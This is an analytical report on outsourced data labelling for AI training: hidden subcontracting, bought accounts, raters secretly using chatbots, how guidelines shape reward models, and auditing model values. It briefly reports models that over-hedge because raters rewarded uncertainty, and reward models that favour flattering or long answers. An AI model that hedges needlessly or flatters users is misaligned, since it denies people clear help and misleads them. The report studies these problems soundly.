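These counts show that a market exists but not how large it is. Some sellers are swindlers, and many members of a group may never buy anything. The investigations also didn't compare work done on bought accounts with other work.

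When an account owner hires someone else to do the tasks, the owner becomes an extra intermediary the client doesn't know about. AlgorithmWatch calls this "chain lengthening". It resembles a garment factory passing an order to an unauthorised workshop, except that one person with a spare account can do it. People also trade accounts where the outsourcing chain is short. Uber, DoorDash and similar companies deal with their drivers through a single platform, yet Tech Transparency Project's *For Sale on Facebook* found 80 groups, with more than 800,000 members in total, that traded driver accounts for these apps.

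Someone working through a bought account may still do good work. A Kenyan mathematician might solve problems better than the Canadian whose name is on the account, and has good reason to be careful, since poor work can get the account suspended. But the client will have a false record of who did the work, which matters if it wanted, say, Canadian views on whether an answer was polite.

The harm is easier to calculate when one person controls several accounts. Clients often give the same item to several people and accept the majority's answer. Suppose, as an illustration, that three people each choose between two labels and each is wrong 20% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is wrong when exactly two of them err or when all three do:

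3 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.104

The client therefore gets the wrong label 10.4% of the time, about half as often as it would from one person. If one person runs two or all three of the accounts and gives the same answer on each, the error rate returns to 20%, because two matching votes decide the label.

A client that measures quality by agreement might even think the data had improved. Three independent workers would all agree on only 52% of the items, while one person with three accounts could submit the same answer from each account on every item and get the highest possible score.

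### Answers written by AI

Workers who secretly use a chatbot create a similar problem. For *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects, where people rate and criticise ChatGPT's answers. Some of these projects have more than ten thousand contractors. Two of the three interviewees said people had lost their jobs for using AI, and one said it was the quickest way to get removed. Another admitted using it and shared what appeared to be a termination letter. Mercor, which had hired two of the three, said its contracts forbid using language models and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used one.

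Cox also spoke to someone who had worked for various AI companies and sometimes chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one. This person doubted that it made much difference, because hundreds of others were rating too. That may be right for random choices, which tend to average out over many ratings. Deliberately bad choices consistently favor worse answers, but one person among hundreds would still have little influence.

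AI use by crowd workers also worries academics who collect data from them. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had asked crowd workers for written answers, and 44 had seen responses generated by AI. The figure was 60% among those with more than five years of experience, who may be better at recognising AI text or may have run more studies and so had more chances to see it. The survey did not measure what share of answers came from AI.

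Catching workers who use AI is difficult. Scale's supervisors were advised to use a detection tool, but a guide for reviewers on OpenAI projects forbids such tools as unreliable. Reviewers are instead supposed to judge the overall pattern, without revealing what made them suspicious. The signs include repetitive wording, AI-style punctuation and very fast work. Among the academics who had seen AI responses, 64% also relied on style, mentioning writing that sounded like AI. Only 20% had workers admit to using AI, yet 39% had rejected submissions. Some of the rejected workers may have written their own answers.

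Other checks rely less on a reviewer's instinct. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026), a study in which people labelled posts about well-being, blocked known AI browser tools and flagged anyone who selected and copied a post. It also hid three questions that told workers which answer to give in every batch of 30 posts, and discarded the work of anyone who failed two. These checks would catch a careless worker, but probably not one who reads the posts carefully and types them into a chatbot on a phone.

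An AI-written label may also be more accurate than an honest human one. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, language models agreed with human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with one another. Crowd workers, who were unable to copy and paste because the researchers wanted to discourage AI use, agreed with the annotators less than the models did. A worker who cheated with a good chatbot might therefore have raised the measured quality of the data.

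If a worker asks a chatbot for the answer, the client is paying for an opinion it could have got without the worker. If three workers consult the same chatbot, they will probably make the same mistakes, and a majority vote will not correct them. The problem is worse when the developer wants an independent check on its own model. Some of OpenAI's contractors judge whether ChatGPT is too flattering, and a rater who leaves that judgement to ChatGPT may feed the model's existing habits back into training.

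All of this can happen without many tiers of outsourcing. The academics in the survey had the same problem when they collected data from crowd workers for their own studies.

### What contractors can add

An extra company can also make the data better. One of the Indian centres provided live support for shops without checkouts, and its staff corrected the bill when the AI could not tell what a customer had taken. The client had not paid for quality control, but the centre checked every completed task at its own expense, hoping to persuade the client to pay for dedicated checkers. A manager reported 99.5% accuracy.

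Working in an office helped too. On one occasion three or four annotators worked together on the bill of an adult who had come in with three children. The children ran around picking up products, and the adult put many of them back. Each annotator followed one child through the video, and then they agreed on what the family had actually taken. Someone alone at home on a crowdwork platform would have found this much harder. (It was also invisible in the centre's own statistics, which assigned each answer to one person.)

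Intermediaries also find specialists. *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that recruiters have offered civil rights attorneys that hourly rate, and companies such as Mercor also place doctors and engineers with AI developers. A developer could advertise for these experts itself, but a company that already has their applications will probably find them faster.

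Recruiting specialists helps only if they do the work. Casilli, one of the sociologists who studied the Madagascar supply chain, accuses Scale in *The Meta-Scale AI Partnership* of deliberately mismatching workers and tasks to justify low pay. He cites an investigation by the media organisation Africa Uncensored, which found that thousands of highly qualified "AI tutors" had been left without work. Mindrift, another recruiter of AI trainers, advertised more than 5,770 jobs between March and July 2025, but many recruits waited weeks or months for a task, according to the Pulitzer Center (2025). Even when a contractor has qualified people in its network, a client still needs to ask who completed its order.

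Contractors can remove bad workers, but they sometimes remove good ones by mistake. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* describes internal lists in which Scale classed workers as high quality, low quality or cheating, and noted that it had banned some of them in error. A company that needs to know who is doing the work also has a reason to collect more information about its workers, but closer monitoring reduces the privacy of honest workers too. In October 2026, Euronews' *Why should Big Tech know what you’re working on?* reported accusations that Scale was spying on its AI trainers.

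Removing the contractors would not eliminate the errors either. In the wheelchair experiment, the researchers wrote the instructions and used only one platform. Even the best group, which had full rules and could earn a bonus, got 13.3% of the labels wrong. An AI company's own staff might do better because they can ask colleagues about the purpose of a task, but none of these studies measured their accuracy.

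### Tiers, pay or weak checks?

None of the studies isolates the effect of the number of tiers. The wheelchair experiment varied pay and instructions but always used one platform. The Indian researchers saw how targets changed people's behaviour but had no comparison group working directly for the clients. The American survey recorded workers' opinions about training and time, not their errors.

GlobalLogic, a contractor that works on Google projects, is one place where a useful comparison should be possible. It employs some data workers itself and gets others through at least seven staffing companies, according to AWU-CWA and TechEquity. The staffing companies form a second tier beneath Google, although they supply people and do not take over the project. The workers they supply often have worse terms. Temporary employees get no paid holidays, and contractors get no paid time off, even when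 they are ill.

If GlobalLogic gave both groups the same tasks, it could compare their error rates, but any difference could reflect pay, benefits and experience as well as the extra employer. A better test would randomly send identical batches of tasks with known answers through either one contractor or a chain of three, while keeping the workers' pay, guidelines, deadlines and quality checks the same.

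If the longer chain still produced more errors, a lead firm would have a reason to shorten it. If the difference disappeared, the firm could improve its data without shortening the chain, by requiring these conditions in its contracts and checking that workers received them.

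## How much do outsourced workers shape a model's values?

Many questions people ask chatbots have no answer key for checking a worker's choice. If someone asks whether it is wrong to eat meat, a cautious answer sets out the main positions and leaves the user to choose, while a firm one argues that it is. An AI company has to decide how firm its chatbot should be, and people at several other companies may alter that decision before it affects what users read.

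### From a published principle to an answer

The largest developers now publish some of their principles on such questions. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues write in *Claude's Constitution* (2026) that Anthropic's model, Claude, should by default give balanced information on political and social topics and avoid volunteering opinions, and that it should try to represent several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. OpenAI wants its models to avoid steering users with an agenda and to default to objectivity. Salon (2025) reported that Meta says it is working to train models that can explain both sides of a contentious issue.

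All of these aims favour the cautious answer about meat, but someone else still has to make many decisions about how to apply them. One person might think the question has no moral consensus, while another might think the suffering of farm animals settles it. An answer might also mention both sides but give one three paragraphs and the other a single sentence. A worker comparing two answers needs to know whether that counts as balance.

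The lead firm's researchers usually answer questions about the model's values in the labelling guidelines. A supplier may then shorten the guidelines, translate them or add examples. The supplier's trainers explain them to the workers, and its reviewers decide which choices count as mistakes. The lead firm's engineers then train a reward model on the workers' choices and use it to adjust the main model.

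Some of a finished model's behaviour is a default that can be changed. For example, Anthropic lets operators, the businesses that build products on Claude, switch off balanced treatment of controversial topics for purposes such as debate practice.

| Step | What happens to the rule on contested questions | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Published principles | The company states a general aim, such as balance | The AI company's leadership and policy staff |
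| Labelling guidelines | The aim becomes instructions and examples | The lead firm's researchers, and supplier staff who reword or translate them |
| Training and review | Workers learn how to apply the instructions | The supplier's trainers and reviewers, and the client when it answers questions |
| Worker's choice | One answer beats another | The worker, within the limits that reviewers accept |
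| Reward model | Many choices become scores | Engineers, who decide which choices to include and how to combine them |
| Final model | High-scoring answers become more common | Engineers, and later operators and users, within the company's limits |

### What working instructions look like

Companies seldom publish their labelling guidelines, but a mistake at Scale AI exposed some in June 2025. Scale managed work for its clients in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open, and Business Insider reviewed thousands of pages across 85 of them. According to TechRepublic, at least seven were confidential manuals for Google projects. They described problems with Google's chatbot, then called Bard, such as its difficulty with complex questions, and how contractors should address them. Meta's files included standards for how expressive a chatbot's speech should be. The files for xAI, Elon Musk's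 AI company, described at least ten projects. One, "Project Xylophone", consisted of 700 prompts meant to improve conversations on a wide range of subjects.

These instructions have a different purpose from Anthropic's published constitution, which gives reasons for the values it wants Claude to have. The Google manuals dealt with whatever Bard was doing badly at the time. A contractor could follow such a manual and change the chatbot's behaviour without reading Google's general principles. However, TechRepublic's account of the leak includes no example of a rule on moral questions, so it cannot show whether the clients' instructions contradicted their public positions.

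Anyone with the link could also edit some of the documents. They could have changed a rule, and a contractor might have had no way to tell the new wording from the client's. TechRepublic does not report that anyone made such a change. Scale said it was investigating and had stopped users from sharing its documents publicly.

A Meta document obtained by Reuters gives a clearer example of the gap between public aims and working rules. The document, which is more than 200 pages long, defines what Meta's staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when they build and train its chatbots, according to the Reuters report carried by Global News. Meta wrote that the standards did not necessarily describe ideal or even preferable answers, but the document still classed it as acceptable for a chatbot to describe a child in terms that showed the child was attractive.

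The two kinds of document differ partly because a company publishes the behaviour it hopes for, while a worker checking answers needs to know the lowest standard that passes. A contractor who rejected such a description of a child on moral grounds would have departed from Meta's guidelines.

xAI gave its own staff, whom it calls tutors, instructions about contested moral questions. In a training document, it told them to look out for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture", according to *Inside Grok’s war on woke*, a Business Insider investigation reposted by BusinessGhana. The sample prompts for xAI's chatbot, Grok, included whether it would be acceptable to misgender the former athlete Caitlyn Jenner to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. Direct employment makes it easier to tell who gave such instructions, but the tutors still had to apply them.

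### How choices become a score

The usual way to turn workers' choices into the reward model's scores is the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

P(A preferred to B) is the probability that a worker chooses answer A over answer B. r_A and r_B are the reward model's scores for the two answers, and exp is the exponential function, which raises e (about 2.718) to the power in brackets. The probability depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding ten points to both doesn't change it. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%.

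During training, the developer adjusts the scores until the formula's predictions match the workers' choices as closely as possible. Turning the formula round gives the gap that fits a particular share of choices:

r_A − r_B = ln(P/(1 − P))

Here ln is the natural logarithm, the inverse of exp. Suppose the client's guidelines tell workers to prefer the answer that presents the main views fairly, and workers choose the cautious answer about meat 70% of the time. The fitted gap is ln(0.70/0.30), or 0.85. A supplier then rewords the rule to ask for the answer that deals with the question fairly and directly. If workers now choose the cautious answer 55% of the time, the gap falls to ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.20. The cautious answer still scores higher, but its lead has shrunk by more than three-quarters.

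A single worker would struggle to have this much effect. If the 70% came from 1,000 choices and one person switched ten of them from the cautious answer to the firm one, the share would fall to 69% and the gap to 0.80. The reworded rule has a larger effect because it applies to every worker.

A lead firm could detect the change by comparing batches of choices from before and after the rewording. With 1,000 choices in each batch, a fall of 15 percentage points would be about seven times the standard error, the usual measure of random variation. But unless the firm knew that the supplier had changed the wording, it might attribute the difference to new workers or harder questions.

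The next stage of training can magnify the gap. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, to earn high scores but subtracted a penalty when the model moved too far from its earlier way of answering. A number called β sets the size of the penalty. Leaving aside an extra term that OpenAI added to preserve the model's general abilities, perfect training would give this result:

odds of A over B after training = odds before training × exp((r_A − r_B)/β)

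Suppose the model has only these two answers, starts out equally likely to give either, and β is 0.2. It would give the cautious answer about 99% of the time with a gap of 0.85, and about 73% of the time with a gap of 0.20. Real training is messier, and a real model has countless possible answers, but the direction of the effect is the same. Under the original rule, 30% of the choices favoured the firm answer, yet the model would almost never give it. The engineers who set β can therefore change how often the model takes a position without altering the guidelines or hiring anyone new.

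The formula also gives the same fitted gap for different kinds of disagreement. A share of 70% could mean that seven in ten workers always want caution and the others never do, or that every worker is slightly unsure. A company might want to treat a lasting moral disagreement differently from hesitation.

### OpenAI's 40 contractors

InstructGPT is old by AI standards, but OpenAI described the workers who helped train it in unusual detail. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Scale AI and Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers. Most were English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. They wrote example answers and ranked the model's attempts. They followed detailed instructions and asked OpenAI's researchers about difficult cases in a shared chat room.

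Coyne notes in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) that OpenAI tended to reject candidates who agreed with its researchers less than 75% of the time. This screened out some of the people whose opinions differed most from OpenAI's, but a contractor's own opinions could still enter the data.

Those who got through had considerable influence on individual questions. A worker ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, and the researchers converted each ranking into pairs, so a ranking of nine answers produced 36 comparisons. To save money, OpenAI had only one contractor judge most comparisons. The reward model's data covered about 33,000 prompts, or roughly 800 per contractor if they shared the work evenly.

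Contractors who produced training data for OpenAI agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. OpenAI also hired a separate group from the same suppliers to test the model. This group did not take the screening test, yet its members agreed 77.3% of the time. The higher figure suggests that screening was not the main source of agreement, unless the second group had easier comparisons. In OpenAI's earlier work on summaries, researchers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so the contractors' disagreements were not necessarily a sign of poor work.

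Combining several people's choices can bring the data closer to the researchers' preferences. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports that in that earlier project, taking the most common choice of three workers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. InstructGPT mostly lacked this protection against one person's unusual taste, though a majority vote would also have removed some minority views.

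One instruction to contractors may have made InstructGPT hedge more. OpenAI told them to reward epistemic humility, meaning an honest admission of uncertainty. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that nobody could accurately predict the result and listed several possibilities, although the pumpkin would almost certainly explode. The researchers suspected that contractors had favoured hedged answers because of the instruction and that the reward model had learned to do the same.

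They did not test this explanation by training another model without the instruction, so it remains plausible but unconfirmed. If it is right, the contractors changed the model by following OpenAI's instruction, and their personal views on uncertainty had little effect.

### Do workers' own views get through?

Many critics worry that a model will pick up the opinions of whoever happened to label its data. The InstructGPT researchers accepted that some judgements might depend on a contractor's beliefs, culture and personal history. A vegetarian and a cattle farmer could follow the same rule about balance and still disagree about whether an answer about eating meat was fair to both sides.

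*Reward Model Perspectives* (Yang, 2025) compared reward models' opinions on controversial topics with those of different demographic groups and found that they matched several groups poorly. Some of the models also systematically rewarded harmful stereotypes. Prompting them to favour a particular group's preferences was not enough to fix the problem.

*The Ghost Annotator* (2026) compares models with individual people who had labelled content moderation data. It treats each model as another annotator and measures how similar the model's pattern of judgements is to each person's. It then takes the quarter of people closest to the model and checks which social groups are overrepresented among them. On one dataset, small versions of Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen were both closest to men. Llama was also closest to people aged 30 to 50 and people from the Indian cultural sphere, while Qwen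 was closest to people aged 18 to 30 and people from Arab cultures.

Neither result shows that a model's views came from outsourced workers. A model's views can resemble those of Indian men in their forties even if none of them worked on it. Reward models are also trained on other text before they are trained on comparisons. OpenAI built InstructGPT's reward model from a version of GPT-3, which had already been trained on a vast amount of internet text, so some of a reward model's opinions may come from the people who wrote that text.

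A better test would have two groups of workers compare the same answers under the same guidelines. Researchers would train a separate copy of the same model on each group's choices and see whether the copies answered new moral questions differently. They could then keep the workers the same and change the guidelines, to compare the workers' influence with that of the guidelines.

In *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020) argue that the focus on workers' backgrounds distracts from the people who give them instructions. In the summer of 2019 they did several weeks of fieldwork at two image-labelling companies. The Buenos Aires company employed about 200 data workers, mostly young people from very poor neighbourhoods, for $1.70 an hour. The Sofia company had three salaried staff and about 60 freelancers, nearly all refugees from the Middle East.

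The researchers observed the work, sometimes took part in it, and collected 24 interviews, including some with managers at labelling companies in Iraq, Kenya and India and with staff at a Berlin company that buys labelled images. They sorted passages from the interviews and their field notes by theme, and settled on "imposition of meaning" as the central theme.

In one project in Sofia, a client emailed instructions for classifying faces in photographs. Workers had to choose a sex, an age group and one of seven ethnicities: Caucasian, Chinese, Indian, Japanese, Korean, Latino or Afroamerican. The list had no category for people from the Middle East, so most of the company's workers would have had to choose another category for themselves. Yet Ali, the annotator who managed the project, said that nobody had asked him any questions about it. He found the labels obvious because the instructions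 contained all the information he needed.

A project in Buenos Aires gave workers more freedom. A potential client wanted several companies to classify the vehicles in footage from a petrol station, and let them invent the categories. The team argued about whether an SUV was a car and whether ambulances needed their own category, but the quality analyst said they tried to guess what the client would value most. A reviewer on the team recalled that on an earlier project she had been certain about an interpretation until the client rejected it, and then concluded that she had been wrong all along.

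Questions at this company went from the annotator to a reviewer, then to a team leader and the quality department, and finally to the client. People higher in this chain had more authority over how to interpret a picture, and the workers mostly accepted this. Miceli and colleagues do not accuse the clients of bad intentions. Some workers preferred clear instructions because their deadlines were short and ambiguous work was stressful.

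This is good evidence that clients can override workers' interpretations and that workers may learn to anticipate what a client wants, but weaker evidence that workers' backgrounds hardly matter. The researchers deliberately chose companies with traditional management because they expected decisions to be easier to trace, so people working alone on crowdwork platforms may be freer to use their own judgment. Several of the Sofia interviewees also spoke limited English and may have called the labels easy partly because they could not explain their doubts. Workers also have more to interpret in an argument about eating meat than in a photograph of a car.

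Both positions can be right about different parts of the same task. If the guidelines tell workers to reject any answer that takes a side on eating meat, a vegetarian and a farmer will probably reject the same answers. If the guidelines ask only for balance, workers must decide whether each side got a fair hearing, and their own views could easily affect that decision. Reviewers can correct a choice that breaks a clear rule, but will find it harder to show that a judgement about fairness was wrong.

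Companies also choose how much freedom to give workers. Coyne points out that Anthropic's researchers took nearly the opposite approach to OpenAI's in 2022. They mostly let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, and did not remove people for disagreeing about those words. But they also ran a chat channel where workers could discuss hard cases, which gave the researchers some influence over the answers.

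Coyne distinguishes three reasons for using workers' judgements, each of which calls for a different kind of worker. A company may want people to apply its own preferences to more cases than its staff have time for, which is how OpenAI used its contractors. It may want evidence about something its staff do not know, such as whether a medical claim is true or whether most people would find a joke offensive. Or it may want a representative group to decide how a model should behave.

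Mixing these purposes can make it unclear who is responsible for a model's values. A company could select workers who agree with it, correct those who don't, and then present its chatbot's answer about meat as the product of human feedback, implying that the public had some say. Coyne warns that this would appear to shift responsibility away from designers who had kept most of the control. Coyne's argument is philosophical and rests on how companies describe their methods, so it doesn't measure how often this happens.

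### Does AI feedback remove the workers?

Developers now get many of these judgements from AI. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic uses a method it calls Constitutional AI, in which Claude critiques and revises its own answers during training using written principles, so that Anthropic doesn't have to rely solely on human feedback. Anthropic says Claude also writes training conversations and ranks possible responses, and that the company can use all of this material to train later versions of Claude. A model could therefore make the comparison on the meat question that a contractor once made.

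This gives the people who write the principles more direct control, since no supplier needs to explain the rules to a thousand workers. But according to Coyne, a model judging whether an answer is balanced takes its idea of balance from the text it was originally trained on, which reflects the moral views and habits of the people who wrote it. If the judging model also learned from human comparisons, the preferences of some of the workers who made them may still affect its judgements.

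Anthropic's announcement gives no figure for the share of rankings that still comes from people. Anthropic has been a client of Mercor, so it has not stopped paying for human judgement.

OpenAI describes how it intends its models to behave in the Model Spec, which it presents as a public framework in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) announced a set of tests of how well models follow it. If a supplier reworded a rule and made the finished model too firm or too evasive, tests like these could reveal the problem. OpenAI could then correct the model without finding out which worker or company was responsible. However, OpenAI warns in the *Model Spec* (2025) that the public version may leave out details and that its production models do not yet fully follow it.

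Much of the human work that remains involves rubrics. Eliza Partika, a freelance journalist in California, worked for Scale AI's platform Outlier, where she rated chatbots' responses to real, anonymised conversations. In Nieman Lab's *Meet the journalists training AI models for Meta and OpenAI* (2025), she said that a cover letter had to include the experience the job required, make grammatical sense and have the right tone, and that an explanation of Hamlet's soliloquy had to agree with current thinking about it.

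A rubric like this gives the grader less discretion than a simple choice between two answers. Partika could look up a scientific fact, and another grader would probably reach the same conclusion. Tone and "current thinking" still require judgement, but they affect only part of the mark. The person who writes the rubric has more influence than the grader because they decide what earns marks.

Suppose a rubric for the question about meat awards four points for presenting at least two positions fairly and deducts three for taking a side. A chatbot trained on those marks will learn to stay neutral. If the rubric's writer changes the deduction into a three-point bonus, the chatbot will learn to present the positions and then choose one. The developer can apply the new rubric to thousands of the chatbot's answers, so one edit could have far more effect than the ten choices out of 1,000 that the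 worker switched.

When a supplier provides the rubric writers, influence over the model's values is still outsourced, but fewer people have it. Like annotators, rubric writers have more or less freedom depending on who checks their work. A client can reject any rubric it dislikes, but it may find it harder to overrule a specialist. For example, if a company hires a heart surgeon because its own staff don't know what good advice looks like, it has little basis for rejecting the surgeon's view of how bluntly a model should describe the risks of an operation.

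xAI made a similar change within its own workforce. In September 2025 it laid off about 500 people, a third of its data annotation team. The Week's *Elon Musk-led xAI fires around 500 Grok AI trainers* (2025) reported that the cuts focused on generalist tutors, while Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk's Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees* noted that xAI was still hiring tutors who specialized in subjects such as medicine and finance. One company's staffing decision can't establish a trend, but it fits the wider demand for professionals to write and grade rubrics.

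Expertise is a good reason to let a doctor decide whether medical advice is accurate, but a weaker reason to let anyone decide how firmly a chatbot should answer a moral question. A philosopher could probably explain the arguments about eating meat better than most crowdworkers could, but that doesn't give the philosopher a right to choose the answer that millions of people will read.

Coyne describes a more serious attempt to address this problem, a version of Constitutional AI in which an outside group, chosen to represent the public, writes the principles the model applies. The company would still have to choose the group, turn its principles into training data and decide how much weight to give them.

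## Can a model's values be traced to the people and instructions behind them?

A chatbot that argues against eating meat may have learned to do so from its developer's principles, a supplier's rewording of the guidelines, the writer of a rubric, or the text its developer started from. To find out which, an auditor would need a provenance record showing who produced each piece of training data, under which instructions and through which companies, and what anyone changed afterwards.

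### What the record would need to contain

| Entry | What it would tell the auditor |
|---|---|
| Guideline versions, with dates | Which wording workers had when they made their choices |
| Worker pool | Where the workers lived, what they knew and how a company selected them |
| Contractors by tier | Which companies reworded, translated or checked the work |
| Answers before anyone combined them | Whether workers agreed or a majority outvoted the rest |
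| Discarded items | Whose answers reviewers rejected, and why |
| Later filtering | What the lead firm's engineers removed or gave extra weight |
| Training run | Which version of which model learned from the batch |

The separate answers matter because combining them can exaggerate agreement. Suppose each worker independently picks the cautious answer about meat 70% of the time. If three people judge every pair and the contractor keeps only the majority's choice, the cautious answer wins whenever two or three of them pick it:

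3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.784

The file then shows 78% support for caution, and the reward model learns from that figure.

Discarded answers can reveal an unwritten rule. For example, a company might have neutral guidelines while its reviewers reject every answer that takes a side. Looked at alone, the remaining answers would seem to reflect the workers' own preference.

### Where a subcontract breaks the record

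Suppose a lead firm sends tier 1 a batch of comparisons on contested moral questions, with guidelines for workers to prefer the answer that presents the main views fairly. Tier 1 is short of people, so it passes the batch to tier 2 without telling the lead firm. Tier 2 rewords the rule to favor an answer that is fair and direct, hires people for a week, and returns a spreadsheet of final choices. Tier 1 delivers the spreadsheet under its own name.

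In the spreadsheet, 55% of the choices favour the cautious answer, instead of the 70% that the original wording would have produced. The lead firm's record now lists the wrong guideline version, contractor and worker pool, but it would look complete to an auditor who started with the lead firm. Tier 1 knows tier 2's name but may never have seen the new wording. Tier 2 has the wording and the workers' details, but it has no contract with the lead firm and may delete everything after it gets paid.

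This example is invented, but such a gap is possible because companies have a limited view of their own supply chains. Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025) warn in *AI Supply Chains* that more can happen out of a company's sight as the chain gets longer.

A record of who labelled the data can also be wrong when there is only one contractor. Dias found Brazilians who classified posts and advertisements for Meta through Appen. They earned about 10 cents per item and had a target of 40 items an hour. The posts covered subjects such as politics and floods in Brazil. Under pressure and without adequate guidelines, workers often asked ChatGPT for help, so any record that listed these labels as Brazilian workers' judgements would have been partly false. An auditor with every file at both companies might have missed this. Dias discovered it by joining the groups where workers swapped advice, although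 Appen's terms prohibit them from discussing confidential information there.

Even accurate records may be split between companies. When a supplier's staff work on the client's software, as Tech Policy Press reported about Sama, the client probably holds the log of each answer and the supplier holds the contracts and staff details. An auditor would have to combine both sets of records.

### Three ways to audit a model

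In a behavioural test, an auditor examines the finished model. The auditor could ask a chatbot a thousand versions of the question about meat, in several languages, and count how often it takes a side. If the chatbot is public, the auditor needs no permission or records. The test shows how the model responds to the questions asked, but not why it responds that way.

A model's behavior is hard to trace to its source because different decisions can produce the same result. How often the chatbot takes a side depends on the gap between the two answers' reward scores divided by β, the number that limits how far training changes the model. Tier 2's rewording leaves a gap of 0.20, so with β at 0.2 the ratio is 1 and the chatbot takes a side 27% of the time. If nobody had reworded anything, the gap would be 0.85, but with β set at 0.85 the ratio would still be 1 and the chatbot would take a side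 just as often.

The two chatbots give the same answers about meat, although one results from a contractor's mistake and the other from an engineer's choice. Asking about other subjects might help an auditor tell them apart, because a higher β would weaken the reward model's influence on every subject, but the auditor would need another version of the model for comparison. Hopkins and colleagues describe the general problem that different combinations of inputs can lead to the same behaviour, so the inputs can't be identified from the finished model.

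A records audit can show that workers were using version 4 of the guidelines on a certain day, that version 4 favoured direct answers, and that a named manager approved it. This is the best evidence of what the company intended. But it can't show that the workers' batch of comparisons had any effect on the model, since the developer may also have trained on a million others that favoured less direct answers. The audit also depends on the records being truthful.

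Data attribution is the attempt to trace a model's behaviour to the training examples that caused it. If it worked reliably, it would provide the causal evidence that is missing from the paperwork.

### How well data attribution works

The most direct test is to train the model again without the suspect data and see whether the behaviour changes. Doing this for every item would cost far too much, so researchers estimate the result. In 2017 Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted an older statistical tool, the influence function, to modern machine learning:

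influence of z on q = −∇f(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

In this formula, z is one training example and q is the behaviour to explain. L(z) is the model's error on that example, and f(q) measures how likely the behaviour is. Each ∇ lists how the quantity after it would change with a tiny change in each of the model's parameters, and ᵀ turns that list from a column into a row. The matrix H describes how the total training error curves as the parameters change. A positive result means that giving the example slightly more weight in training would make the behaviour more likely.

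H has a row and a column for every parameter, so for a model with a billion parameters it would have a billion billion entries, and researchers have to approximate it. In 2023 Roger Grosse and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, did this for models with up to 52 billion parameters. The training passages that most influenced an answer often shared only words with it in smaller models, but tended to share its ideas in larger ones. Any single passage had only a slight effect. The models had learned from raw text but had not yet been trained on human preferences.

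Later results are mixed. In 2024, Tyler Chang and colleagues at Google traced facts in a model with 8 billion parameters. An ordinary text search was better at finding passages that stated a fact, but their attribution method was better at finding passages that changed the model's answer. So the text that looks like the source of an answer may not have caused it. The same year, Zhe Li and colleagues found that influence functions performed poorly in most settings on fine-tuned language models, partly because of errors in the approximation, but more basically because a change in a model's parameters doesn't necessarily produce a matching change in its behaviour.

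Reward models may be easier to study, because they usually learn from much less data than the main model. In 2025 Taywon Min and colleagues used influence functions on reward models to find comparisons in which labellers had favoured answers for being long or flattering. This is closer to what an auditor of data work needs, but the researchers already knew to look for these biases. To explain why a finished chatbot argues about meat, an auditor would also have to trace how the reward model affected the main model.

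Attribution also depends on the provenance record. Even if a perfect method traced a behaviour to 400 comparisons, the auditor would still have to look up who made those choices and what instructions they had. With good contractor codes, a lead firm could take a simpler approach and retrain its reward model without one contractor's batch. That would take less compute than retraining the main model, and it would show the effect of the whole batch, which is more useful than knowing which single comparison mattered most.

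### What companies disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) provides the most systematic comparison. It is the third edition of a yearly assessment by researchers at Stanford and other American universities, who contacted 23 developers and scored 13 on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Seven companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six from public information. Two researchers scored each item independently, agreeing 89.4% of the time, and companies could then contest the scores.

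Twelve indicators cover how a company acquires its data. Three of these concern data work: who supplies new human-generated data, what instructions the developer gives, and where workers are located and how they are paid and protected.

| Company | Total score out of 100 | Data acquisition score out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | 12 |
| Writer | 72 | 7 |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | 11 |
| Anthropic | 46 | 3 |
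| Google | 41 | 4 |
| Amazon | 39 | 2 |
| OpenAI | 35 | 1 |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 2 |
| Meta | 31 | 4 |
| Alibaba | 26 | 2 |
| Mistral | 18 | 0 |
| Midjourney | 14 | 0 |
| xAI | 14 | 0 |

The average total score was 41, down from 58 in 2024. That comparison exaggerates the decline, because 55 of the indicators were new and the team had made others stricter. But seven of the nine companies that were scored in both years lost points. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's summary page, reports that the share of contacted companies willing to submit a report also fell, from 74% to 30%.

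Readers can learn little about data work from a total score alone. Google earned its four data acquisition points for information about its web crawler, notices to users and synthetic data, but Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* shows zeros on all three data work indicators. On the indicator for instructions, Google cited a general commitment to give workers verified materials but did not provide any. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* records no information on the same indicator.

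Full marks would not give an auditor much of a provenance record either. Where a vendor manages the workers, a developer must disclose only the instructions it sent to the vendor. The lead firm in the example could publish its original guidelines, earn the point, and still know nothing about how tier 2 reworded them. A company can also earn the point for labour practices by admitting that it doesn't know what they are. This is sensible for measuring candour, but it means a company can get a perfect score without knowing what happens in the lower tiers.

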